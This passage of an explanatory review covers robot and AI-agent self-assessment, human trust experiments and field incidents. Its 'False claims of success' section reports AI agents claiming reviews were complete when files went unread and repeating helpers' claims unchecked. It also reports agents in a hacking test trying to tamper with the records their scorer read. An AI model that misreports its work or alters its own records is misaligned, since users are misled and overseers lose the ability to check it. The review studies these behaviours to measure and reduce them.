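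Faulty grading is unlikely to explain the gaps in the coding studies. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, GPT's average estimate of 73% would be right only if 38 of the 65 repairs that failed the automated tests were actually correct. Some of them may have been. Robots' results can also be misgraded. A simulator may count a bowl as "on the plate" when it is balanced on the rim, and a delivery record may depend on whether the customer complains. An external judge's own error rate needs to be measured on a sample that people have carefully checked before the judge is used to assess a machine's overconfidence.

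### False claims of success

The estimates described so far can be honest and still wrong, as when an agent gives itself a 73% chance of success and succeeds 35% of the time. An agent can also make a false claim about what it has done, such as reporting that it read every file when its own record shows that it never opened half of them. That claim is false even if the work turns out well, and the agent already had the evidence against it.

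*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents claim to have done more work than they did. Twelve recent models were each given five review tasks, such as checking a billing system for security flaws or a collection of mathematical proofs for mistakes. Each task had between 100 and 519 files to read, few enough to fit in the models' working memory. Software counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's record. Another language model then compared the final report with the count and, if the review was incomplete, classified whether the report disclosed the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed the review was complete.

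In 774 of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. It claimed a complete review in 53% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27% and admitted it in 20%. The share that misled the reader, by false claim or omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Reviews falsely reported as complete missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for reviews in which every file was opened. Reviews reported as incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew that more checking was needed.

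In an experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to share the work among helper agents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, but misleading reports still fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%. A false report can get through when an agent relays a helper's claim without checking it.

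These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on a Claude Opus model. The model that classified the reports could also have made mistakes, but the count of unread files doesn't depend on that model and was lenient towards the agents.

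An agent can make a false claim without skipping work. When given a single proof with a faulty step, an agent sometimes restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported having checked it line by line. It had opened the file, so the main measure would not have detected this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. This looks more like a perceptual error than a cover-up, though the reader gets the same false assurance.

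Reports from ordinary use contain similar claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a coding agent's report and the agent conceded the point. Of 339 false or unsupported claims, 69% overstated the task's success. The collection includes only claims that someone noticed and the agent conceded, so it shows which kinds are common among detected errors, but not how often agents make them. Agents may also concede too readily when a user objects.

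### Did training reward the claims?

Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing claim to have read 500 files scores as high as reading them and takes far less work, and honestly admitting to not having read them may score lower. Faulty automated tests have a similar effect. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that passing wrong code reinforces the behaviour that produced it, and failing correct code penalises good work.

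The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which training on human ratings made language models better at convincing the raters without a matching gain in correctness. This is good reason to think that training can reward false claims of success. It is still unknown whether training caused the false claims in the 12-model test, because Smyth and colleagues did not examine the models' training and could not vary it.

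They offer a second explanation that doesn't depend on a gullible grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, then "do the work" and "report that the work is done" would have earned the same reward every time. Training couldn't have favoured one over the other, and the difference would appear only on longer and more tedious tasks. The remedy for a gullible grader is to give it access to the record of the run, while the remedy for easy tasks is to train on harder ones.

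OpenAI reported reducing o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In the test by Smyth and colleagues, 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading, about half of them through explicit false claims. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't automatically carry over to admitting that a possible one is unfinished. It doesn't prove that the training failed, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

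The kind of error to expect in a robot's report depends on which part of the system writes it. A controller trained only to imitate demonstrations is not rewarded for its confidence score, so the errors in Zollo and Zemel's tests are poor estimates rather than rewarded false claims. If a language model plans the robot's work or summarises it afterwards, and its training scored the summary, that training may have rewarded false claims. Platt scaling cannot correct such a claim, because a sentence like "all twelve valves inspected" has no number to adjust. Someone has to check it against the robot's position log and camera images.

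A record of an agent's actions is good evidence against a false claim only if the agent can't write to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that some agents expected the scorer to read their records and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked actions.

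## Experiments on how people judge a robot with and without its self-report

The harm from an inaccurate self-report depends on what people do after reading it. A dispatcher who sees "95% likely to succeed" may send the robot, ignore the figure, or subtract 20 points based on experience. People also judge robots that report nothing, by how they move and talk and how their earlier runs went. To measure these judgements, experimenters either ask people how much they trust the robot or record whether they hand it a task, take over the controls or call off the run. The answers measure stated trust and the actions measure reliance, and one can change without the other.

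### Stated trust and the decision to delegate

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In each round the drone could search one of two locations, which differed in weather and number of targets. Players could let the drone choose the location or give up a few points to choose it themselves. They won the points for the targets only if the search succeeded.

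Each player had one of four drones. A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Both came in a cautious version and a version that took more risk to find more targets. Players saw the results of five searches, then made decisions about mapping and fire-fighting without seeing any results.

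Players could roughly tell the drones apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones' capability at 0.52 on average and the incapable drones' at 0.29. When they had to pick a description of their drone from a list of four, between 53% and 70% chose correctly, depending on the drone. A second group, who believed that another person was choosing the locations, did worse. Of those with the incapable, cautious drone, 53% described it as capable and cautious, and only 25% chose the correct description. Xie and colleagues suggest this happened because the drone's safe choices gave it more successes. A dispatcher could make the same mistake with a delivery robot that turns down difficult runs, since turning them down would raise its success rate even if it drove poorly.

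Players also extended their judgement of the drone to a skill they had never seen it use. Their capability ratings changed by an average of 14 points out of 100 between searching and mapping, which need the same skills, and by 17 points between searching and fire-fighting, which need different ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, considering that no player had watched the drone put out a fire.

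Stated trust did not fully predict who would delegate. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models of the decision using AIC, a score that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters. A model with stated trust alone scored 82 points worse than one that also included the drone's perceived capability, its perceived appetite for risk and the player's own preference. Statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as strong evidence for the better-scoring model. Removing only the perceived appetite for risk from the fuller model worsened the score by a similar amount, 84 points.

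This is probably because the same belief about a drone makes some people delegate and others take over. In the fitted model, when players rated the drone 20 points higher for risk-taking, their odds of delegating rose by about 55% if they preferred the riskier option and fell by about 30% if they preferred the safer one. A single trust rating can't capture this difference because it doesn't measure whether the person shares the robot's goal.

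The part of stated trust that perceived capability and risk-taking didn't explain still strongly predicted delegation. But players who thought they were working with a person reported more trust than those who thought they were working with a robot, and delegated no more often, even though the same software made the choices for both groups. The experiment also tested only how well beliefs predict delegation, not whether players delegated to the right drones.

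### What ratings measure besides reliability

The clearest way to find out what besides performance affects a robot's rating is to keep its performance fixed and change something else. *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust* (Cameron, de Saille and colleagues, 2021) did this with films of a wheeled robot guiding a visitor through a university building. The robot leaves the lift on the wrong floor, explores briefly, goes back and then finds the right room. The four versions of the film differed only in what the robot said after the mistake. It said nothing, apologised, explained how it knew it was on the wrong floor, or both apologised and explained. Each of 326 people watched one version online.

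| Rating | With and without an apology | With and without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (1 to 5) | 3.67 and 3.38 | No significant effect |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3.56 and 3.81 | 3.78 and 3.60 |
| Intention to use the robot (1 to 7) | 4.57 and 4.24 | No significant effect |
| Deceit (1 to 7) | None reported | 2.16 and 2.47 |

These effects are small, each accounting for 1% to 4% of the variation between people. They can't reflect differences in the robot's reliability, because it made the same mistake and recovered in the same way in every film. The apology lowered people's opinion of the robot's ability but made them more willing to use it. Across all the films, how much people liked the robot was the main predictor of whether they intended to use it. Perceived integrity added a little to the prediction, and perceived capability added nothing significant. Cameron and colleagues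 note that little was at stake, and that capability might matter more if an error caused real inconvenience or danger. The viewers were also imagining a future choice and didn't have to follow the robot anywhere.

The word "trustworthy" is ambiguous. Cameron and colleagues asked viewers how well each of 16 adjectives described the robot, then used a statistical method to group adjectives that people rated alike. "Trustworthy" was grouped with "competent" and "reliable", but its link to "honest" and "loyal" was nearly as strong. In their earlier, similar study, it was grouped only with the words about honesty. They suggest that watching a robot make a mistake leads people to think about reliability when they read the word. If so, equal trust scores from two experiments may not mean the same thing.

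Information about who controls a robot may also affect ratings. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2025), invited 33 people to a house where Pepper, a humanoid robot, asked them to do several tasks. They told 16 people that the robot was acting by itself and 17 that a person was controlling it. A person controlled it in both cases. The 17 also saw the control room and watched someone check the robot before each task, so the groups differed in more than what they were told.

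People who believed the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere, averaging 6.4 against 5.2 (p = 0.04). Ratings for reliability, capability, ethics, warmth, competence and discomfort did not differ significantly. With seven independent comparisons, the probability of at least one significant result by chance is about 30%, so the sincerity finding needs repeating.

Behaviour did not differ significantly between the groups either, although with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. For example, 81% of those who thought the robot was autonomous filled a cat's bowl when it asked, compared with 65% of the others. People in both groups were often obedient. Of the 33 people, 25 showed the robot an identity document and 24 filled the bowl. In the bowl task, the robot approved a bottle labelled "diluted cleaning solution" if people held it up.

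Fallahi and colleagues think people may have complied because they saw it as their role in an experiment. This is a problem for measures of reliance in general. An action is better evidence of reliance than a rating of what someone will do, but in a laboratory it may show trust in the experimenter rather than in the robot, since the experimenter would presumably prevent real harm, such as the poisoning of a cat.

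People's confidence in their own understanding of a robot can mislead. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people predicted where a robot was about to move. When the robot signalled its intention through body motion, their predictions became more accurate, but their average confidence was 4.2, compared with 4.7 when it gave no signal, so a designer who chose signals by people's confidence would undervalue body motion. Text and spoken signals raised confidence above 5.5 and also brought the highest trust ratings.

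### Clumsy successes

Human judgement can also capture differences in quality that the success rate leaves out. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three experts grade the quality of 908 runs that had counted as successes. The runs came from three vision-language-action models, on four tasks and two types of robot. The experts found large differences in quality. In some runs, the robot hit other objects, dropped things repeatedly or took an unstable path, and a few successes looked like luck.

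Valle and colleagues then compared the experts' grades with five measures of movement quality and eight measures of the controller's uncertainty. Four of the uncertainty measures use the controller's output probabilities. For π0, which doesn't pick its movements from a list, they took the probabilities from an earlier stage of the network. The four measures are:

- one minus the highest probability;
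- one minus the gap between the two highest probabilities;
- one minus the sum of the squared probabilities;
- entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly over more options.

The gap measure and the squared measure can differ on which of two scenes leaves a controller more uncertain. Suppose the controller gives its preferred movement a probability of 0.6 in both scenes. In the first, it gives two alternatives 0.3 and 0.1, and in the second, it gives four alternatives 0.1 each. Uncertainty is higher in the scene with one strong rival according to the gap measure (0.7 against 0.5), but higher in the scene with four weak ones according to the squared measure (0.60 against 0.54).

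The other four measures use the robot's movements, mainly how abruptly its commands change from one to the next. The idea is that a controller wavering between two ways of gripping a cup will produce unsteady commands.

Several of the measures had a moderate to strong correlation with the experts' grades. π0 was an exception, because its execution was poor and its self-assessments were generally optimistic. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it is almost inevitable, because a measure of abrupt commands records the same jerkiness that a person can see. The correlation also comes from successful runs only, so it can't establish that a high uncertainty score predicts failure. Valle and colleagues do report separately that some of the measures distinguished successful runs of different quality from failed ones.

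A person who watches a robot drop a cup twice before placing it has good reason to expect trouble next time, even though the run was recorded as a success. A low rating for such a run may therefore predict later runs better than the robot's perfect record does. Testing this would require the success rate on later runs of the same kind, which expert grades of past runs don't provide.

### A simulated robot that reports before it drives

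The 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues is one of the most direct tests of what a self-report adds. They recruited 155 people online and had each one get a simulated robot across a grid 31 squares wide and 8 high. The map showed only the robot, the goal, and areas the robot had already explored or that were within range of its sensors. Obstacles blocked the way, debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself, and a crater ended the run in failure.

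Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the run. They began each run with 5 points and lost 0.1 for every manual move, 3 for aborting and 5 for failing, but none for automatic moves. The points they had left decided their bonus pay. Aborting therefore left them with more points on average than letting the robot drive only if the robot was more than 60% likely to fail. Driving 20 moves by hand used 2 points, so it was better than letting the robot drive if the robot was more than 40% likely to fail and the participant could do the job safely.

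The robot's report appeared above the map before the run. It gave one of the five labels from "very bad" to "very good", computed from simulated runs as explained earlier. Conlon and colleagues varied three things:

- *The report.* Some participants saw the label that the method had computed, which Conlon and colleagues call an informed report. The rest saw a label drawn at random from the five.
- *The driving.* For some participants the robot followed its plan. For the rest it followed the plan only half of the time and otherwise moved at random.
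- *Whether there was a report.* Every participant also did a set of runs with no report.

Participants did not know which kind of report or driving they had. After each set of four runs, they rated the robot's reliability and capability on a standard trust questionnaire.

#### Fewer failures, more aborted runs

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report (p < 0.0001). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1. However, their test statistic of 19.8 over 904 runs implies a value of about 0.15. Both values are smaller than 0.35, the effect of giving people a robot that followed its plan.

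Participants also aborted more runs when there was a report. Aborting is sensible if the label is "very bad" and the robot would otherwise be lost in a crater, but it means that failures can fall without deliveries rising. The statistical test compared successes, failures and aborted runs together, so its p-value doesn't show how many of the avoided failures became successes. An aborted run may be far better than a failed one for a million-dollar rescue robot, but a parcel that has to arrive today will be late in either case.

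The test also can't show whether the *accuracy* of the reports made the difference, because it compared informed reports only with no reports. Any label above the map might have made people more careful. If random labels had reduced failures equally, the 100 simulations used to produce the informed reports would have added no benefit. Checking this requires comparing informed reports with random ones, but Conlon and colleagues plotted the results for random reports without testing them.

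The informed reports were not always accurate. Conlon and colleagues describe simulating the robot's planned policy to produce each label. Some participants had a robot that made random moves half of the time, so its label described a better driver than it was. These reports were presumably overconfident, and the test combined them with reports from robots that followed their plans. The result therefore averages the effects of good and bad self-assessments, and the benefit of accurate reports could be larger.

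#### Who drove

Conlon and colleagues measured reliance by the division of control:

(robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

The value is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the value is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

Participants drove more themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair", "good" or "very good". With informed reports alone, there was also a clear difference in how much they drove between the two bad labels and the two good ones. People still let the robot do some of the driving after a bad report, which could be bias towards using it or a reasonable decision to let it handle the easy stretches.

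Participants tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate, so a self-report can make over-reliance or under-reliance worse as easily as it can reduce them. One random label in five is "very good", and a participant who acts on it may leave the robot to drive into a field of craters. A participant who acts on a random "very bad" spends points on driving that the robot would have done correctly.

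#### Why trust ratings barely moved

The robot's driving had a large effect on stated trust. When the robot followed its plan, people rated its reliability 1.0 standard deviations higher and its capability 1.13 standard deviations higher. Compared with no report, informed reports raised reliability ratings by about 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.25) and capability ratings by about 0.1 (p = 0.06), as estimated from the published test values. Neither rise was statistically significant.

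Even the p-value of 0.06 is probably too low. The tests assume several hundred to more than a thousand independent ratings, but 155 people each filled in two questionnaires, which gives only 310. The analysis seems to have counted each rating four times, once for each run in the set. Correcting this would roughly halve the test statistics and raise the p-value for capability to about 0.2. The effect of good driving is so large that it would easily remain significant.

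Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants rated the robot's driving and didn't count the quality of its reports as part of its performance. A simpler reason not to expect trust to rise is that accurate reports should lower it about as often as they raise it. Suppose a robot has ten runs ahead, five easy ones with a 90% chance of success and five hard ones with a 30% chance. Without reports, a user might reasonably put every run at 60%. With accurate reports, the user puts the easy runs at 90% and the hard ones at 30%, which still averages 60%.

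A questionnaire at the end would show no change, even though the user could now act very differently. The robot alone would complete 6 of the 10 runs on average. If the user took over the five hard runs and always succeeded, the average would rise to 9.5. The report is useful because it shows how one run differs from the next, and a single rating after four runs averages out those differences.

### Useful cues compared with random ones

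An experiment with a ship-recognition aid includes the comparison missing from the 2022 robot study. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) gave students a simulated periscope and asked them to identify the type and heading of 96 ships. A speaking assistant named SAM suggested an answer for each ship, which the student could accept or replace. SAM was right about half of the ships.

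SAM spoke in a monotone to some students. With others, its voice randomly fell, as in a statement, or rose, as in a question. With the rest, its voice fell when it was right and rose on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

Carter and colleagues measured how well students accepted the right suggestions and rejected the wrong ones. Their measure, d′ (d-prime), is 0 if a student accepts both kinds equally often and grows as the student separates them better. The average was 2.06 with the monotone voice and 2.16 with random inflection, which is about what a student would score by accepting 85% of the right suggestions and 15% of the wrong ones. The average was 4.54 with informative inflection, which corresponds to accepting about 99% of the right suggestions and 1% of the wrong ones.

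This is strong evidence that a confidence cue improves reliance only when it is informative. Two features of the experiment made the benefit larger than we could expect with a real robot. First, the cue was perfect (an AUROC of 1), while detectors for real robot arms on unfamiliar tasks reached no more than 0.64. Second, only the students given informative inflection learned beforehand what it meant and practised until they could recognise it, so the others had no reason to act on the random inflections. In Conlon and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants given random labels thought the labels meant something and followed them.

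Trust ratings distinguished the voices much less clearly than behaviour did. Average ratings were 4.55 for the monotone, 4.90 for random inflection and 5.39 for informative inflection. The evidence that ratings differed between the random and informative voices was negligible, although students who heard the informative voice relied on SAM far more accurately. A designer who had only the trust ratings could have concluded that any inflection was enough, whether or not it was informative.

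SAM's appearance made no detectable difference to trust or reliance. Half of the students saw a humanoid robot's face, which other people had picked as the most competent and trustworthy of ten, and half saw a camera lens.

### Displays that people like but trust no more

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), tested whether the format of a confidence display matters. Their 74 participants accepted or rejected the labels a classifier proposed for 160 images, half of them blurred and cropped. Each participant tried four versions of the display. One had no confidence information, and the others showed it as a bar graph of the most likely labels, as percentages, or as colours for high, medium and low.

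People generally preferred the versions with confidence information, but these didn't appear to increase their trust. Trust depended mainly on whether the classifier was right, and also on image quality and the person. Ingram and colleagues had predicted that confidence displays would raise trust overall. As the example of the ten runs shows, an accurate display need not do that, so the lack of an increase doesn't mean the displays were useless.

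Bennette, summarising earlier experiments on image classifiers, reports that performance affects trust most, but that displaying accurate confidence leads to higher trust when performance drops. This makes sense, because people have little reason to check the confidence of a classifier that is nearly always right.

Results are more consistent in studies of whether users adjust their trust at the right times. According to Ingram and colleagues, Desai and colleagues (2013) found that confidence signals from a navigating robot helped users lower their trust when the robot's confidence was low and raise it when the robot's confidence was high. They also cite Verame and colleagues (2016), who found that people accepted an automated document reader's decisions more often when it displayed "very high" confidence than "medium" or "low" confidence.

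In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) aim for a person who shares control of a robot to trust it, ideally, in line with its performance from moment to moment, which limits both excessive and insufficient trust. They describe ways to measure this alignment in real time. By their criterion, a robot's warning before a difficult stretch works if the operator's trust falls.

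A robot can report its confidence through movement instead of a number or label. In *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013), the robot hesitates by turning slowly towards the person before giving advice with low confidence. Such signals need no screen and little attention, but their calibration is much harder to check than that of a report like "60% likely", and a worn motor might cause the same slow turn.

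### When the report is overconfident

People who notice that a machine is overconfident may stop relying on it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024) studied people working with AI advice whose stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. Without information about the AI's confidence and performance, participants had trouble noticing the mismatch, and either ignored correct advice or followed wrong advice. Showing them the AI's confidence and feedback on its performance helped them notice. But those who noticed tended to distrust the AI and reject its suggestions, and their joint results with it got worse.

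Ignoring a robot's overconfident reports is understandable, but it wastes useful information, because the reports can still rank tasks correctly. Few people can correct the numbers in their heads after seeing only a handful of results, so it seems better for engineers to correct them before anyone sees them.

Confident wording can also mislead people when a system reports no number. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimate the accuracy of language models because of how the answers are worded. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more likely to be right. Robots that describe their plans through a language model could have the same effect on their users, since a fluent account of how an arm will lift a bottle contains no information about how often it drops one. This extrapolates from text to machines that people can watch,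 and someone who has just seen the arm drop a bottle may be harder to persuade.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction work. The robot fetched building materials in one task, and counted bricks and reported the number in the other. Trust rose after successes and dropped sharply after failures. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly.

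The robot in this experiment apologized but didn't forecast its performance, and neither this experiment nor the one with Pepper varied how confident the robot said it was. They therefore don't show whether people would follow an overconfident physical robot as readily as Conlon and colleagues' participants followed labels on a screen. People might follow a physical robot less readily because they can see it wobble, or more readily because they find it harder to overrule. Naderi and colleagues cite emergency-evacuation experiments in which people under pressure sometimes followed robots that had proved unreliable.

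### What changes with experience

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and the effect of a report may change as people learn how much to trust it. In Carter and colleagues' study, students received the correct answer after every ship. Between the first 16 ships and the last 16, students who heard the informative voice got better at telling SAM's right suggestions from its wrong ones, but those who heard the random voice did not.

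Experience can also make people less careful. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most important case is the user who trusts a robot too much after many routine handovers, which a single session can't reveal. The robot's hardware may be wearing out while the user's confidence grows. The paper recommends measuring users' behaviour in preference to their attitudes, over repeated interactions, and comparing their beliefs about a robot's confidence and sensing limits with measurements of the robot.

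Each person in the 2022 robot study made only eight runs, too few for this kind of complacency to develop. Suppose a robot reports "good" before every run and succeeds 95% of the time. Over eight runs, a user has about a 66% chance of seeing no failures, and so no evidence that a run can fail after a "good" report. By the hundredth run, the user will almost certainly have seen a few failures, but may also have stopped reading the reports.

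## Field trials and records of deployed robots and vehicles

Light and ground conditions can't be controlled outdoors, and an undetected failure can destroy the robot. In one early trial, a drone flew through a dense forest using a single forward-facing camera. Its software estimated the distance to the trees from how the image changed as the drone moved. Strong sun, blur or a quick turn on the spot could ruin the estimate, and the planner might then choose a path into a tree.

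### A drone that predicts when its vision will fail

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, gave this drone a failure predictor that uses the camera images, not the vision software's output. They reasoned that an image can be recognisably difficult even when nobody knows the right answer. One network processes single frames, and another processes the motion between frames. A simpler classifier turns their combined output into a failure score between 0 and 1.

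Training it required a measure of how well the vision software had done on each image. During data-collection flights, the drone also carried a pair of stereo cameras, which measure distance more directly. The vision software and the stereo system each classified a set of possible flight paths as clear or blocked. The image's performance score was the share of paths that the vision software classified correctly, taking the stereo result as true. This saved people from labelling hours of video by hand. However, the stereo result can also be wrong, and low sun that washes out the image from one camera may wash out the images from the other two.

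When the failure score exceeded 0.5 in flight, the drone interrupted its plan and moved without turning for three seconds, to avoid a crash and get a picture under better conditions. It resumed the plan once the score improved. Daftry and colleagues report that the system handled uncertain situations effectively. They had designed the emergency moves by hand for a few known kinds of failure, and they kept the drone on a light tether throughout to comply with federal rules.

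### Reassessment when events depart from the model

The drone's predictor learns from images on which the vision software did badly. Event-triggered reassessment, the check on planning models mentioned earlier, instead needs a model of the task. The robot reassesses when the surprise index falls below a threshold. This index is the total probability the model assigns to all outcomes less likely than the observed one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 5 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot is at 3 metres. The chance of being at least that far from the predicted position is about 0.046, so the robot would reassess if the threshold were 0.05.

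In the 2023 simulation by Conlon and colleagues, a robot chose among three destinations and avoided craters and patches of dust. To decide when to reassess its confidence, the robot compared the number of obstacles within sensor range with the number the model predicted, so it could reassess before it hit anything. With each method, it attempted 100 deliveries on a map that stayed correct and 100 on a map whose obstacles moved after ten steps. Reassessment led to significantly more successful deliveries than a single assessment at the start when the obstacles moved, but it had no advantage when the map stayed correct. The robot's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, which a supervisor could take as a sign that the robot needs less help.

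Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, moved the method to a physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle called a Jackal. This was still a laboratory test. The robot drove about 4 metres within an area of 4 by 10 metres, a camera system tracked its position accurately, and printed tags identified the obstacles. The researchers either laid sandbags across its path or put a cardboard box in front of it. Every second, the software computed the surprise index for each of the robot's three position coordinates and kept the lowest. The table gives the averages over 20 runs per condition:

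| Condition | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the model includes | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index ranked the conditions correctly on both robots, but the physical robot's sandbags stood out much less than the simulated rough ground. If the model's predictions had the right spread, the index would average 0.5 or less even with nothing wrong. The values near 0.9 mean that the predictions covered far more variation than occurred, which prevents false alarms but makes small departures harder to detect.

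In simulation, computing the index took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took about 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which took more computation but kept the reported confidence closer to what constant reassessment would have given. Conlon and colleagues call this closeness accuracy, but both confidence values came from the same model. The comparison therefore tests whether the robot reassessed at the right times, but does not show whether the robot's confidence matched its success rate.

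They also demonstrated the complete system ten times, with the first author as supervisor. When the box appeared, the robot stopped, and the gap between its real and predicted positions grew until it triggered a reassessment. The robot then reported "very bad" confidence in reaching its goal within 100 seconds. After the supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, the robot reported "very good" confidence and finished the route. The decision to take over was easy because the supervisor knew the algorithm and the robot could not steer around obstacles itself. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a follow-up in which 21 people worked with a physical robot while doing other tasks, but the results are still to come. The method has been tested for aircraft only in simulation. In 2025, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues tested it on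 simulated reconnaissance flights in varying wind (*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*).

### Recent monitors on physical robots

A monitor that works in simulation can be much less useful on hardware. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels. In simulation, its failure predictors caught 99.3% to 100% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. On a physical test bed, the predicted risk still rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and often passed the 50% level that triggers a visual warning. The paper attributes this to differences in motion, timing and image coordinates between the simulator and the test bed. In surgery, a false alarm could lead the operator to withdraw the wire unnecessarily. The paper therefore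 recommends human supervision and recalibration on physical equipment before anyone relies on the warnings.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a better result on a narrower job. A real robot packed reels in 40 trials, during which 18 failures occurred. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. If all 18 failures had occurred in separate trials and ended them, the robot would have completed only 22. No false alarm triggered a recovery. The detection rate was 83%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 94%. The designers had defined the recoveries in advance.

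Unfamiliar failures may have no recovery, so they call for a different response from known ones. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing successes, known failures and anomalies while a four-legged Spot robot reads gauges. The robot can then choose its next action based on which of the three it detects.

### Tesla and the detection of poor visibility

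Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when needed. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software that checks one condition for safe driving, a clear camera view, and warns the driver when that view is degraded.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the software does this adequately. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, it opened the case in October 2024 after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it began an engineering analysis, a step required before it can seek a recall. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, NHTSA knew of nine incidents that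 might be connected to the problem, one fatal and two with injuries, and was examining six more.

According to the regulator's text, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, FSD did not detect that its view was degraded in some crashes, and in some it did not alert the driver in time to react. In many of the crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Failing to detect a degraded view is necessarily an error of self-assessment, but a late alert can follow from a correct assessment made too late, since a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second.

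Software that judges a camera's reliability from the camera's own images may lack the information it needs to detect a failure, like a planner whose map is missing craters. An image washed out by the sun may not show the car ahead or any clear sign that a car is missing. Radar could serve as a partly independent check because glare and dust affect it little, but the software would then have to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

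Tesla updated the detection software after the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. A review of nine crashes can't show how often the new version would give unnecessary warnings.

The investigation was still open in July 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying a report by Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent on 2 July, with answers due by 12 August. The investigation also covers a 2024 change that made the alert for degraded performance yellow instead of red, with no sound. A correct self-assessment doesn't help a driver who doesn't notice the alert. An engineering analysis is not a finding that a defect exists, so for now the failure to detect a limit is only suspected.

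### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Cars that detect their own uncertainty can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

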